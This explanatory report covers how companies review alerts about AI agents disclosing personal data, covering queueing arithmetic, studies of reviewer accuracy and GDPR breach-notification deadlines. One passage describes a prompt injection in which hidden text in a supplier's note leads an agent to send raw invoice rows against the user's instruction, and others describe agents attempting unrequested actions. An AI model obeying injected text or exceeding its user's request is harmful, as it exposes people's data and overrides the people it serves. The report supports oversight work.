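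Respondents said that 35% of alerts were false positives. The other 65% would be nearly 10,000 of the roughly 15,000 alerts that a team reviews in a year, but the same respondents reported an average of only 156 data-security incidents a year. Most of those remaining alerts must therefore have been something else, such as benign triggers, duplicates or minor policy breaches. If each incident came from one reviewed alert, precision would be about 1%.

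Companies with AI security tools reported 47 alerts a day, compared with 79 at companies without them, according to Microsoft (2024). The survey can't show whether the tools caused the difference.

The example company receives nearly fourteen times as many alerts as the largest companies in Microsoft's survey. The base rate and false-flag rate we assumed may be too high for a real company. But companies also choose what their monitors flag, and a team that can handle 50 alerts a day will probably loosen or disable rules until it gets about that many. The alert volumes in these surveys therefore depend on staffing as well as on how much data leaks.

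### The arithmetic of a queue

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of alerts that arrive in an hour, and the service rate, μ, is the number the team can review in an hour. Utilisation, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of the reviewers' available time that the alerts take up.

Alerts arrive in bunches, and some take an hour to review. When three arrive at once, two have to wait, and the reviewer can only catch up in time that would otherwise be idle. At 50% utilisation, half the day is idle and the queue soon clears. At 95%, the reviewer has three spare minutes an hour, and more alerts often arrive before the last bunch has cleared. A reviewer could work at 100% utilisation without keeping any alert waiting if alerts arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly 15 minutes.

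The simplest standard model has one reviewer, alerts that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). In that model, the average wait before a review begins is:

**wait = average review time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)**

With 15-minute reviews, this gives the following waits in working time:

| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 15 minutes |
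| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 24 hours 45 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 50% to 80% adds 45 minutes to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 20 hours. A larger team has shorter waits at the same utilisation because a reviewer is more likely to be free, but its waits also rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

Above 100% utilization, alerts arrive faster than the team can review them, so the backlog grows by λ − μ alerts an hour and the average wait never stabilizes. The backlog stops growing only if fewer alerts arrive, reviewers work faster, the team adds reviewers, or someone decides to leave alerts unread.

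### Staffing the example company

If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the example company's 1,089 daily alerts take 272 hours. An analyst with six productive hours can review 24 alerts a day, so the company needs 46 analysts on duty. If its agents are as busy at weekends as on weekdays and its analysts work five days a week, it has to employ about 65.

The team needs at least 46 analysts. Together they can review 1,104 alerts a day, 15 more than the 1,089 that arrive, so utilisation is 98.6%. Even if alerts arrive independently of each other, the daily total will typically vary by about 33 in either direction (the square root of 1,089). If one analyst is ill, capacity drops to 1,080 and the backlog starts to grow.

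If a faulty rule produced 500 extra alerts in one day, the company would need 33 days to clear them with 46 analysts. With 55, utilisation would be about 82% and clearing them would take a little over two days. The nine additional analysts may look idle in an ordinary week, but cutting them to save money would leave the company without enough spare capacity to clear such a backlog quickly.

The time per alert affects staffing even more. The company would need 31 analysts at the SANS paper's 10 minutes per alert and 227 at Prophet's 75 minutes. The 15-minute figure covers only triage. If each of the 90 real alerts then needs a 75-minute investigation, that adds 112 hours of work a day, which would require 19 more analysts. A company can measure its own review times in a week, and should do so before deciding how many people to hire.

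It should also deal with its benign triggers first. The exception for payslips sent to the payroll firm would remove 300 alerts a day and save 75 hours of triage, the work of 12 or 13 analysts.

Few companies will hire 46 people for this. Suppose the example company has ten analysts, as many as a typical SOC has for all its work, and they do nothing but triage. They review 240 alerts on the first day and leave 849 unreviewed. If the team works in order of arrival, a new alert then waits about three and a half days. After ten days, the backlog is 8,490 alerts and the wait is 35 days. Five more analysts would slow the backlog's growth from 849 alerts a day to 729.

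### Choosing what to leave unread

Ten analysts have to leave most of the alerts unread, and the order in which they read them determines which ones. The comparison below assumes they recognise every real disclosure they read.

If the team reviews alerts in order of arrival, it finds about 20 real disclosures a day, because 90 of every 1,089 alerts are real. But the disclosures it finds are older each day. By the end of day 30, the team has reviewed 7,200 alerts and is still reading those from day seven. Because the team has not formally skipped any alerts, a manager may believe that everything is under control, even though every disclosure from the past three weeks is unread. In the case of the rota sent to a cleaning contractor, the company would ask for its deletion more than three weeks late.

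Ranking alerts by severity lets the analysts review the apparently worst cases on the same day. About half of the respondents to Alahmadi and colleagues' survey said they used severity ratings to process alerts. Suppose the ranking is fairly good and puts 60 of the 90 real alerts among the top 240. The analysts then find three times as many disclosures as they would by reading alerts in order of arrival. The other 30 stay unread, and they are likely to be the same kind every day. For example, a monitor that ranks alerts by the number of records involved will put a customer list near the top and an email with one employee's psychiatric diagnosis near the bottom.

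Low-ranked alerts can include a fair number of real cases. According to Project Awesome, a directory of software and reports, the security vendor Intezer examined over 25 million alerts and found that nearly 2% of low-severity endpoint alerts, which concern individual computers and similar devices, were genuine incidents. If 2% of the example company's 849 unread alerts were real, the company would miss about 17 disclosures a day.

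A company can rank alerts by rarity instead of severity. Yang and colleagues found that computers involved in successful attacks had unusually rare combinations of alerts, although they could test this on only three attacks. For agents, a comparable signal might be a message to someone the agent has never written to before. That would move the cleaning contractor's rota up the list if the agent had never emailed the contractor, but it wouldn't move up a wrong attachment sent to a regular correspondent.

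If the analysts choose 240 of the day's alerts at random, each alert has a 22% chance of review. They again find about 20 real disclosures, all from that day, and leave about 70. A good ranking would find far more, but a random sample lets the company estimate how many disclosures it missed, which it can't do by reviewing only the top of a ranked list. If 20 of the 240 reviewed alerts are real, or 8.3%, then about 71 of the 849 unread ones probably are too.

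The analysts could also combine the two methods by reading the 200 highest-ranked alerts and 40 random ones from the rest each day. They would miss a few real disclosures ranked just below the cut-off. But within a month they would have read 1,200 low-ranked alerts, enough to tell whether 1% or 10% of such alerts are real and which kinds of disclosure the ranking places too low.

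## How often human reviewers get it wrong

The comparison of reading orders assumed that analysts recognise every real disclosure they read. In practice, they can miss a real disclosure by closing its alert, or they can escalate a false alert. A false escalation wastes an investigator's time, but the investigator usually discovers the mistake. Nobody looks at a case again after a miss, so an organisation learns of its misses mostly by accident.

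When most alerts are false, reviewers can miss many real ones and still have high overall accuracy, which is the share of decisions that are right. Of the example company's 1,089 daily alerts, 90 are real. A reviewer who closed all of them unread would be right 999 times, an accuracy of 92%, but would miss all 90 real alerts. A reviewer who escalated 80% of the real alerts and wrongly escalated 10% of the false ones would be right 971 times, or 89%. Managers therefore need to measure separately the share of real alerts that reviewers close and the share of false alerts that they escalate.

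### Twelve analysts and six cases

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from the European security operations centre where the analysts worked. The cases were a few weeks old so that nobody would remember them. Together they contained 24 alarms and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six cases. For each one, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

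| Case | Real threat | Right decisions, of 12 | Right explanations, of 12 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scheduled security scan by an internal server | No | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted network traffic | No | 11 | 1 |
| Computer contacting an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | No | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on an unstable Wi-Fi network | No | 9 | 3 |
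| Malicious script on a computer | Yes | 10 | 4 |

Sixty of the 72 decisions were right, or 83%. The analysts explained 57 of those 60, and in 22 cases, or 39%, the explanation gave the true cause. (The last column adds up to 23, one more than the total Moosmann and colleagues report.)

Only two of the six cases were real threats. Twelve analysts judged both, and of their 24 decisions, 19 were right, four were wrong and one was blank, so they failed to recognise a real threat 21% of the time. At that rate, the example company's reviewers would fail to escalate about 19 of its 90 real alerts a day, even with enough staff to read them all. But five failures in 24 are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 42%, and even that range is too narrow because it is based on the same 12 people judging only two attacks. They might all have missed a third attack, or all recognised it.

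The centre's software had already blocked both threats, which may have made them seem less urgent. One analyst explained a decision with "action was prevented, it is OK". By contrast, an email that an agent sent to the wrong person has usually arrived by the time anyone reviews the alert.

The right answer was not always clear either. Moosmann and colleagues count the Windows case as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If it was a true alarm, nine of the 12 analysts missed it.

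The analysts also worked alone, although 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. Most complained that they had too little time. Moosmann and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts judged ten alerts each and took a median of 10 minutes per alert. They got 36 of 40 right, and three of the four errors were on alerts the researchers had classed as interesting. Both experiments are too small to give a miss rate that a company could plan with, but they show that trained people who know the network still mistakenly close real cases.

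### Right decisions for wrong reasons

Eleven analysts correctly closed the alarm about developers' traffic, which a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Only one mentioned developer testing. Another wrote that someone had downloaded Ubuntu, an operating system, although this centre treats such downloads as suspicious until someone checks them. An analyst who closes an alarm for that reason is likely to close the next one even when no rule allows the download.

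Managers can't easily tell which analysts reason well. Confidence did not predict good explanations, and one analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest. The three best performers compared several log fields with the centre's database of its own machines.

Reasons also matter if a regulator asks why the organisation did nothing. The GDPR requires a controller to document every personal data breach, including those it does not have to report, so that the regulator can check its decisions. Suppose an analyst closes the alert about the rota with the note "known supplier". Months later, one of the forty employees learns that the cleaning contractor has her sick-leave record and complains. The company can prove that somebody looked at the alert, but not whether the analyst saw the second tab and judged the risk low or never opened it.

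Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have understood more than they wrote. That would not help the company much, because the regulator can judge only from the note, and the analyst may have left by the time the regulator reads it. In a usable note, the analyst names the data, the recipient and the agreement or rule that allowed the recipient to have it.

### False alarms and rare attacks

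Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether people triage worse when more of the alarms are false. They analysed the decisions of 51 volunteers recruited from computing mailing lists, security courses and the IT security office at an American university. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to one account from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% for the other.

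| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were right, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were right, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The two groups were about equally accurate overall, yet most of the second group's escalations were wrong. Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate, but most of the difference in how often escalations were wrong arose because the second group saw more false alarms and fewer real ones. The averages imply that both groups wrongly escalated about a quarter of the false alarms they saw, roughly 7 of 25 in the first group and 10 of 43 in the second.

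The extra time is harder to dismiss. The second group took about 40% longer on the whole task, perhaps because false alarms take longer to rule out or because these volunteers saw too few real attacks to learn to recognize them.

It is unclear whether the second group missed more real alarms. The difference was not statistically significant, and the mean and median point in opposite directions. But each person in that group saw only seven real alarms, so one mistake changed their score by 14 percentage points. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate decline.

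False escalations create a lot of work even when reviewers miss no real incidents. If the example company's reviewers wrongly escalated a quarter of their 999 false alerts, investigators would receive about 250 needless cases a day. At 75 minutes per case, this would take 52 people, more than the 46 who do the triage. The professionals in Moosmann and colleagues' study did better, wrongly calling a false case real in 5 of 48 decisions. At that rate, the company would still need more than 20 people to investigate false alerts.

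The rarity of real attacks may harm reviewers' accuracy more than false alarms themselves do. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60). They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, falling most steeply as the rate approached zero. Layman and Roden suggest that the 86% false alarm rate in their own study may not have been extreme enough to produce this effect.

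At the example company, 92% of alerts are false, which places it between the two experiments. If only 1% of a company's alerts were real, as Microsoft's survey implies, its reviewers would be working at the rate where Sawyer and Hancock found that people performed worst. However, their participants were reading ordinary email, not alerts that software had already flagged.

Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. The paradox is a weak argument against prevention. The checker described earlier would cut the example company's real alerts from 90 a day to about 34. If reviewers missed 20% of the 90, or 18 a day, they would have to miss more than half of the 34 for the company to be worse off.

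Practice on real cases may offset some of the effect. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, summarised by Layman and Roden, one group trained on a set in which 52% of the alarms were real, and another on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained with more real attacks caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A company whose daily queue contains few real disclosures can still train its reviewers on a set with many, and can plant test cases in the queue to keep them in practice.

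### Fatigue or missing context

Security teams often attribute such errors to alert fatigue. In *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (2025), Tariq and colleagues reviewed research on its causes and remedies. The remedies they examined are automation, tools that assist analysts, and closer collaboration between analysts and automated systems. CSIRO, the Australian national research agency where they work, observes in *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* that analysts often ignore much of what automated systems show them.

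Ignoring an alert is a different failure from reading it and getting it wrong. An analyst who has no time for an alert may still be fully attentive, and hiring a colleague would solve the problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, defines alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift.

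Only the last one measures whether people get worse as they work. As evidence for it, Ndichu and colleagues cite reports from practitioners and the impressions of analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. Those impressions may well be right, but none of this evidence compares an analyst's decisions early in a shift with the same analyst's decisions late in it. Layman and Roden's volunteers decided faster as their session went on, which could mean either that they had learned the task or that they were tired. The session lasted under an hour, so it is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift.

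Burnout is better documented. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites studies that link it to heavy workloads, false alerts and poor support from managers. Burnout is a good reason to change the work, but this evidence does not by itself show that burned-out analysts mistakenly close more real cases than rested ones.

There is more direct evidence that reviewers lack context. In an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, which Layman and Roden also summarise, knowing the particular network improved people's decisions more than general security expertise did. Layman and Roden also describe research on other alarm systems, in which people who could not check an alarm tended either to act on every alarm or to ignore them all. A reviewer who ignores every alarm looks tired, but rest wouldn't help if she still had no way to find out who the recipient was.

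Reviewers can also miss context that is available to them. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study complained of missing information, such as what a machine was for or who owned an address. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database, but the analysts did not find it in the five minutes they had for each case.

### People who approve actions one at a time

Some agents ask the user for approval before they send a message or share a file. These approvals resemble triage, except that the user decides before any disclosure. Researchers can vary what the user sees when asked to approve.

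In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action and approved 55% of the improper requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43%. A third saw those details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5%.

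Fatigue can't explain much of that difference. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and the people with the log made fewer dangerous mistakes despite reporting a much higher workload than those with the ordinary prompt. They also took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16, and refused 12.5% of the legitimate requests, compared with 8.3%.

When half of the requests were improper, the log raised reviewers' accuracy from 68% to 77.5%. If only one in 12 had been improper, as with the example company's alerts, the same error rates would have given 88% accuracy with the ordinary prompt and 86% with the log. A manager who looked only at accuracy would then choose the ordinary prompt, even though reviewers using it let through more than half of the improper requests.

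People who had every relevant fact still approved a third of the improper requests, so missing context isn't the whole explanation either. A fourth group saw the same facts, organised so that a single statement described the combined effect of the agent's steps, and approved 24% of the improper requests. Hossain and colleagues estimate the improvement over the log at about 8 percentage points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

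*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no tendency for people who received more prompts to approve more. Such a tendency would be expected if repeated prompts wear people down. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for one scripted day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

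| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---:|---:|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model first, then the person for actions it escalated | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person's own rules first, then the person where a rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 67% |

The people who got the most prompts approved the smallest share of unrequested actions. They still approved 94% of the actions that the task required, so they weren't refusing everything. The third group's figure is harder to compare because its members saw prompts only for the types of action they had chosen to be asked about, and because Yan assigned some late recruits to that group directly instead of at random. Still, the group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules and usually said yes when asked.

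The whole exercise took only about 11 minutes, though, and habits take longer to form. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the check under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

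These reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often people approve a harmful action. They do suggest how fatigue and missing context combine. Someone who can learn nothing from the prompts, however carefully they read, has good reason to stop reading them after a few hundred.

### Whether the recipient should have had the data

A security analyst can often settle a case by identifying a known malicious program or an attacker's server. A disclosure by an AI agent seldom leaves such a marker. The rota, for example, would have been appropriate to send to the occupational health service, so the reviewer has to know who the recipient is and what the people involved agreed.

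Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is improper only because of what the user said at the start and what the agent did several steps earlier.

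A log of each step would at least let a reviewer reconstruct that case, but other agreements are never logged. Suppose an agent sends an employee's medical certificate to a private email address. The address may be the employee's own, her union representative's or her former husband's. She may have asked her manager by phone to send it there. The person who approves the action at the time may know this, but an analyst who opens the alert the next day has to ask someone, and with 24 alerts a day is unlikely to do so often.

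For the same reason, two careful reviewers may disagree. There is little evidence on how often they would disagree about agent disclosures, and the available figures come from related tasks. Three people who labelled 120 software tools for Yan agreed closely, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they labelled what each tool can do, such as delete files or read health data, with its written description in front of them. They did not have to decide whether a particular use was proper.

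Yan's participants did face something like that question. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 let the agent read private messages and 22 refused, although all of them had the same task and saw the same description. Two of them picked at random would agree 53% of the time, little more than the 50% expected if they had each decided by coin toss. They were expressing their own preferences. A company's reviewers apply a common policy and should agree more often, but how much more depends on whether the policy covers the case.

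Knowledge of the organisation affects agreement as well. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, the three researchers who graded the analysts' explanations agreed on 82% of them before discussing the rest. One disagreement was over the only correct explanation of the developers' traffic, which was just "developer test". The grader who had inside information from the centre accepted it, but one without that information found it too vague.

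A company can measure agreement among its own reviewers by having two of them separately judge the same few hundred alerts. The share of alerts escalated by either reviewer that were escalated by both is more useful than the overall rate of agreement. Two reviewers who each escalated a random 8% of alerts would agree on 85% of them, nearly always because both closed a false alert. By the first measure, they would agree only about 4% of the time. The alerts on which real reviewers disagree are worth discussing one by one. For many of them, the company will probably find that it never wrote down what the recipient may receive.

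## Meeting the GDPR's 72-hour deadline

Once a reviewer has recognised a real disclosure, the company has to work out what the law requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, explains how they interpret the duty to notify in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the board's members decide on the fines. A company that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

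### Whether the disclosure is a breach

In September 2026, Spain's data protection regulator received its first notification of a breach caused by an AI agent. The agent belonged to an attacker, so the case is not evidence of how companies report their own agents' mistakes. The GDPR's definition of a breach also covers such mistakes, because Article 4(12) includes accidental disclosure and the EDPB counts incidents that start inside an organisation as well as attacks from outside.

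Whether a disclosure is a breach depends on whether the recipient was authorised to have the data. Sending employees' sick-leave records to the cleaning contractor was a breach because the contractor was not authorised to have them, even though the agent had permission to open the spreadsheet and send email. An analyst who can't find out what a recipient was allowed to receive therefore can't answer the first legal question, which is whether a breach occurred.

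Data that strangers could have opened, but perhaps didn't, are harder to classify. The EDPB gives the example of a web host whose coding error lets any user see any other user's account details. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited the error, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, although the host's clients probably still have to record the incident. For an exposure like Meta's in March 2026, the answer would depend on whether two hours of access logs showed that anyone had opened the data. Claroc's researchers opened a few hundred of the Muse pages, so this reasoning would not apply to at least some of them.

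### When the 72 hours start

Article 33 requires controllers to give notice "without undue delay" and, "where feasible", within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Under this reading, the controller may first investigate briefly and doesn't count as aware during that investigation.

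How much investigation a case needs depends on the evidence. If a stranger reports receiving a customer's data and attaches proof, the company is aware of the breach at once. If the company detects a possible intruder in its network, it becomes aware of the breach when it checks its systems and confirms that the intruder reached personal data.

The EDPB sets no limit in hours for this investigation. It expects the controller to start as soon as possible and, except in unusual cases, to finish soon after the initial alert. In one of its examples, a bank customer phones to report receiving somebody else's statement, and the bank completes its checks within 24 hours.

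On this reading, an unread alert probably doesn't make a company aware of a breach. Nobody has assessed it, and only 8.3% of alerts at the example company are real, which is far from reasonable certainty. But leaving alerts unread gives the company little protection. The EDPB holds that a controller must act on any initial alert, and that if it fails to do so in time and there was a breach, the regulator may treat this as a failure to notify. The regulator can also penalise inadequate security separately, and the EDPB considers the ability to detect breaches promptly an essential part of security. A company with a large backlog may therefore be fined for it even if it hasn't technically missed the deadline.

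Regulators have also punished delays inside a company. In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Twitter's Irish company was the controller, and its American parent processed the data for it. The parent's lawyers decided on 3 January 2019 to treat the bug as an incident, but staff failed to bring in the data protection officer. The Irish company learned of the incident only on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. The Commission ruled that the Irish company should have been aware by 3 January. The fine also covered its poor records of the breach. In 2021, the Dutch regulator announced a €475,000 fine against Booking.com for reporting a theft of customers' data 22 days late.

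In both cases, people had seen evidence of the breach but failed to pass it on or act on it fast enough. An unopened alert is weaker grounds for finding that a company was aware of a breach, but a company that had ignored thousands of them would probably get little sympathy.

### When software decides that a disclosure is real

Automated triage complicates the 72-hour deadline because software may classify an alert as a real disclosure on a Friday night, when no one is at work to read the result. The EDPB's guidelines mention log analysers as a way to raise alerts, but they don't discuss software that determines whether an alert is real.

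A company could argue that only a person can be aware of anything. The guidelines give this some support, since they recommend sending information about security events to "a responsible person or persons" who establish whether a breach exists. But I don't think the argument would help a company that lets the same software close alerts without anyone checking them.

Such a company already treats the software's verdict as its own decision when the software labels an alert false, so a regulator is unlikely to accept that a verdict of "real" does not count.

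The stronger defence is that the software is often wrong. Suppose it correctly labels 81 of the example company's 90 real alerts as real, but also labels 5% of the 999 false ones as real. That is about 50 errors a day, so only 62% of the alerts it labels real are real, which arguably falls short of reasonable certainty. If it mislabels only 0.5% of the false alerts, the figure rises to 94%, and the company would struggle to justify still being unsure. The EDPB doesn't set a percentage for reasonable certainty.

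The safest course is to count the 72 hours from when the software classifies an alert and have the system page someone on call. With the more accurate software, about 86 alerts a day would need a person's attention at the weekend, which would take four analysts instead of the 46 needed to read everything. The analysts would still not see the nine real alerts that the software had dismissed.

### An alert at 18:00 on Friday

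Suppose the mail scan flags the rota at 18:00 on a Friday, after the reviewers have gone home. On Saturday at 10:00, the contractor emails the file to the manager and says it contains other people's sick-leave records. An analyst first opens the alert at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the scan raised it. At 15:00, an investigator finishes checking what the contractor was supposed to receive.

| Possible start of awareness | Time | Deadline | Time left when the analyst opens the alert |
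|---|---|---|---:|
| The scan raises the alert | Friday 18:00 | Monday 18:00 | 9 hours |
| The contractor emails the manager | Saturday 10:00 | Tuesday 10:00 | 25 hours |
| The analyst opens the file | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | 72 hours |
| The investigator confirms the disclosure | Monday 15:00 | Thursday 15:00 | 78 hours |

Without the contractor's email, the 72 hours would most naturally start on Monday at 09:00, because the second tab and the recipient's address are enough to show what happened. The company could claim the extra six hours only if the analyst had real doubt about whether the contractor needed the records. Starting on Friday evening would be harsh if the company had only a simple scan, but realistic if reliable triage software had confirmed the disclosure a few minutes later.

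The contractor's email closely matches the EDPB's example of an outsider who supplies proof, so a regulator might well count the 72 hours from Saturday, even if the manager didn't read the email until Monday. The company should therefore aim to notify by Tuesday at 10:00 at the latest.

Whichever of these deadlines applies, the controller has to notify without undue delay, so a company that has the information it needs on Monday afternoon shouldn't wait until Thursday.

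The 72 hours include nights and weekends. The EDPB refers to a 1971 EU regulation on time limits for how to calculate them. That regulation counts Saturdays and Sundays, but it also requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. This might give a company slightly longer over a weekend, but planning on it would be unwise.

A long queue can use up the whole 72 hours. If alerts wait three and a half days, as they do at the example company with ten analysts, an analyst opens Friday's alert at 06:00 on Tuesday, 12 hours after the earliest of the four deadlines.

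### When a vendor runs the agent

Many companies use agents that a software vendor runs for them. If the vendor handles personal data on the company's behalf, the GDPR calls the vendor a processor and the company a controller. Article 33(2) requires the processor to tell the controller of any breach without undue delay. The processor has to establish only that a breach occurred, and the controller judges the risk.

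In principle, the controller becomes aware of a breach when the vendor informs it. However, the Twitter decision shows that a regulator may date awareness earlier if the arrangements between the two companies failed, so a slow vendor does not necessarily give its customer more time.

The GDPR doesn't set a specific number of hours for a vendor to notify its customer of a breach. The EDPB recommends that the vendor notify the customer promptly and send details later, and it expects the contract to specify how the vendor will meet its duty to notify. For agents, it would make sense for the contract to cover logs too, since the vendor may hold the only record of what the agent read and where it sent that information. The vendor can also notify the regulator on the customer's behalf if the contract allows, but the customer remains legally responsible.

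If one fault in an agent affects hundreds of customers, the vendor has to report it to each of them, and each then has to make its own assessment. If an employee connects a personal agent to the company's mail without approval, as people can with Muse, the employer has no contract entitling it to a warning.

### Judging the risk

Controllers have to notify the regulator of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and the EDPB advises them to notify if in doubt. To assess the risk, they have to consider how severe and how likely the harm could be, given the type of data, the number of people affected, how easily the recipient could identify them and what the recipient might do.

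The EDPB considers harm likely when a breach involves health data, which counts against the company in the rota case. Ordinary data can cause harm too. A name and address seldom cause much harm, but they can if they belong to an adoptive parent and reach the child's birth parent. A list of customers who have stopped their deliveries while on holiday would be useful to criminals, and so would the staff holiday calendar that Claroc found on a public Muse page.

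A trustworthy recipient can lower the risk. When data go by mistake to the wrong department or a regular supplier, the controller may know the recipient well enough to trust it to delete the data. The EDPB accepts that the controller may then not need to notify, although the incident is still a breach.

The cleaning contractor might qualify if it quickly confirmed that only one manager had opened the file and that he had deleted it. If he had already forwarded it to cleaners who see the forty employees every day, the company should report the breach. An analyst can't tell from the agent's log which of these happened, so somebody has to phone the contractor.

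Encryption is another common reason not to notify, but it will rarely apply to incidents caused by agents. A company that loses an encrypted phone usually doesn't have to report it, as long as the key is safe and the company has another copy of the data. But an agent has to read data to use it, and normally sends the data on in readable form.

A decision not to notify can also go out of date. If the company learns in March that the contractor's copy from January is still circulating, it has to assess the risk again.

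### What the first notice must contain

The first notice can be short. Article 33(3) requires a contact person, the likely consequences, the measures the controller has taken or plans to take, and a description of the breach with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. For the rota, the company could write that an AI agent emailed the sick-leave records of about forty employees to a cleaning contractor on Friday, and that the company has asked the contractor to delete them but doesn't yet know who has read them.

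The company can supply the rest in phases. The EDPB calls this a safe way to meet the duty when a company is certain a breach occurred but doesn't yet know its extent. The successful attacks at the Illinois research centre took an average of 53 days to investigate, but a company facing an investigation that long could still send a first notice within 72 hours. If the company later finds that no breach occurred, it can tell the regulator, and there is no penalty for having reported one. A company that misses the deadline has to give reasons for the delay.

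The number of notices may be a bigger problem than their length. If the example company identified all 90 real disclosures flagged each day and had to report a third of them, its lawyers would file 30 notices a day. At two hours each, the notices would take 60 hours of work a day, which would occupy ten people with six productive hours each.

Strictly, the controller has to report each breach separately, but the EDPB allows one "bundled" notice for several breaches that involve the same type of data, exposed in the same way within a fairly short time. A bundled notice might cover the 3,000 links that the faulty setting opened in a day, at least for files with similar contents, but it would not cover thirty unrelated mistakes.

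Some companies also have to notify more than one regulator. A company with no establishment in the EU has to notify the regulator of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed an EU representative. A company based in the EU reports a cross-border breach to a single lead regulator.

### Telling the people affected and keeping records

If a breach is likely to result in a high risk to people, Article 34 requires the controller to tell those affected as well. It sets no 72-hour limit but requires the controller to tell them "without undue delay", which the EDPB takes to mean as soon as possible, in exceptional cases even before notifying the regulator. The controller has to explain in plain language what happened, what the consequences may be and what it is doing about the breach. The EDPB also wants the controller to advise people on how to protect themselves where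 appropriate, and to send the notice as a separate message, not as part of a newsletter.

A controller doesn't have to contact people individually if it had already made the data unreadable to outsiders. It is also exempt if contacting them would take disproportionate effort, but it must then inform them publicly. A third exemption applies if the controller acted immediately after the breach and the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. A backlog makes this exemption much harder to use. A contractor who is called on Friday evening may not have opened a file sent by mistake, but several people may have read it by Monday morning.

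Article 33(5) requires companies to document every breach, reported or not, including its causes, the data affected, the consequences and the remedy. The EDPB recommends also recording the reasons for any decision not to notify. If the example company reported 30 disclosures a day and did not report another 60, it would have to write 60 justifications a day to follow that recommendation. Failure to document a breach properly can itself lead to a fine.

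### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator of a breach. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), controllers would have to notify the regulator only when a high risk is likely. The same threshold already applies to notifying individuals.

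The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, kept the 72-hour deadline in its first three drafts so that regulators would hear early about breaches of highly sensitive data, according to its June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The fourth draft extended the deadline to 96 hours after several governments asked for more simplification. It also limited notification to breaches likely to result in a high risk.

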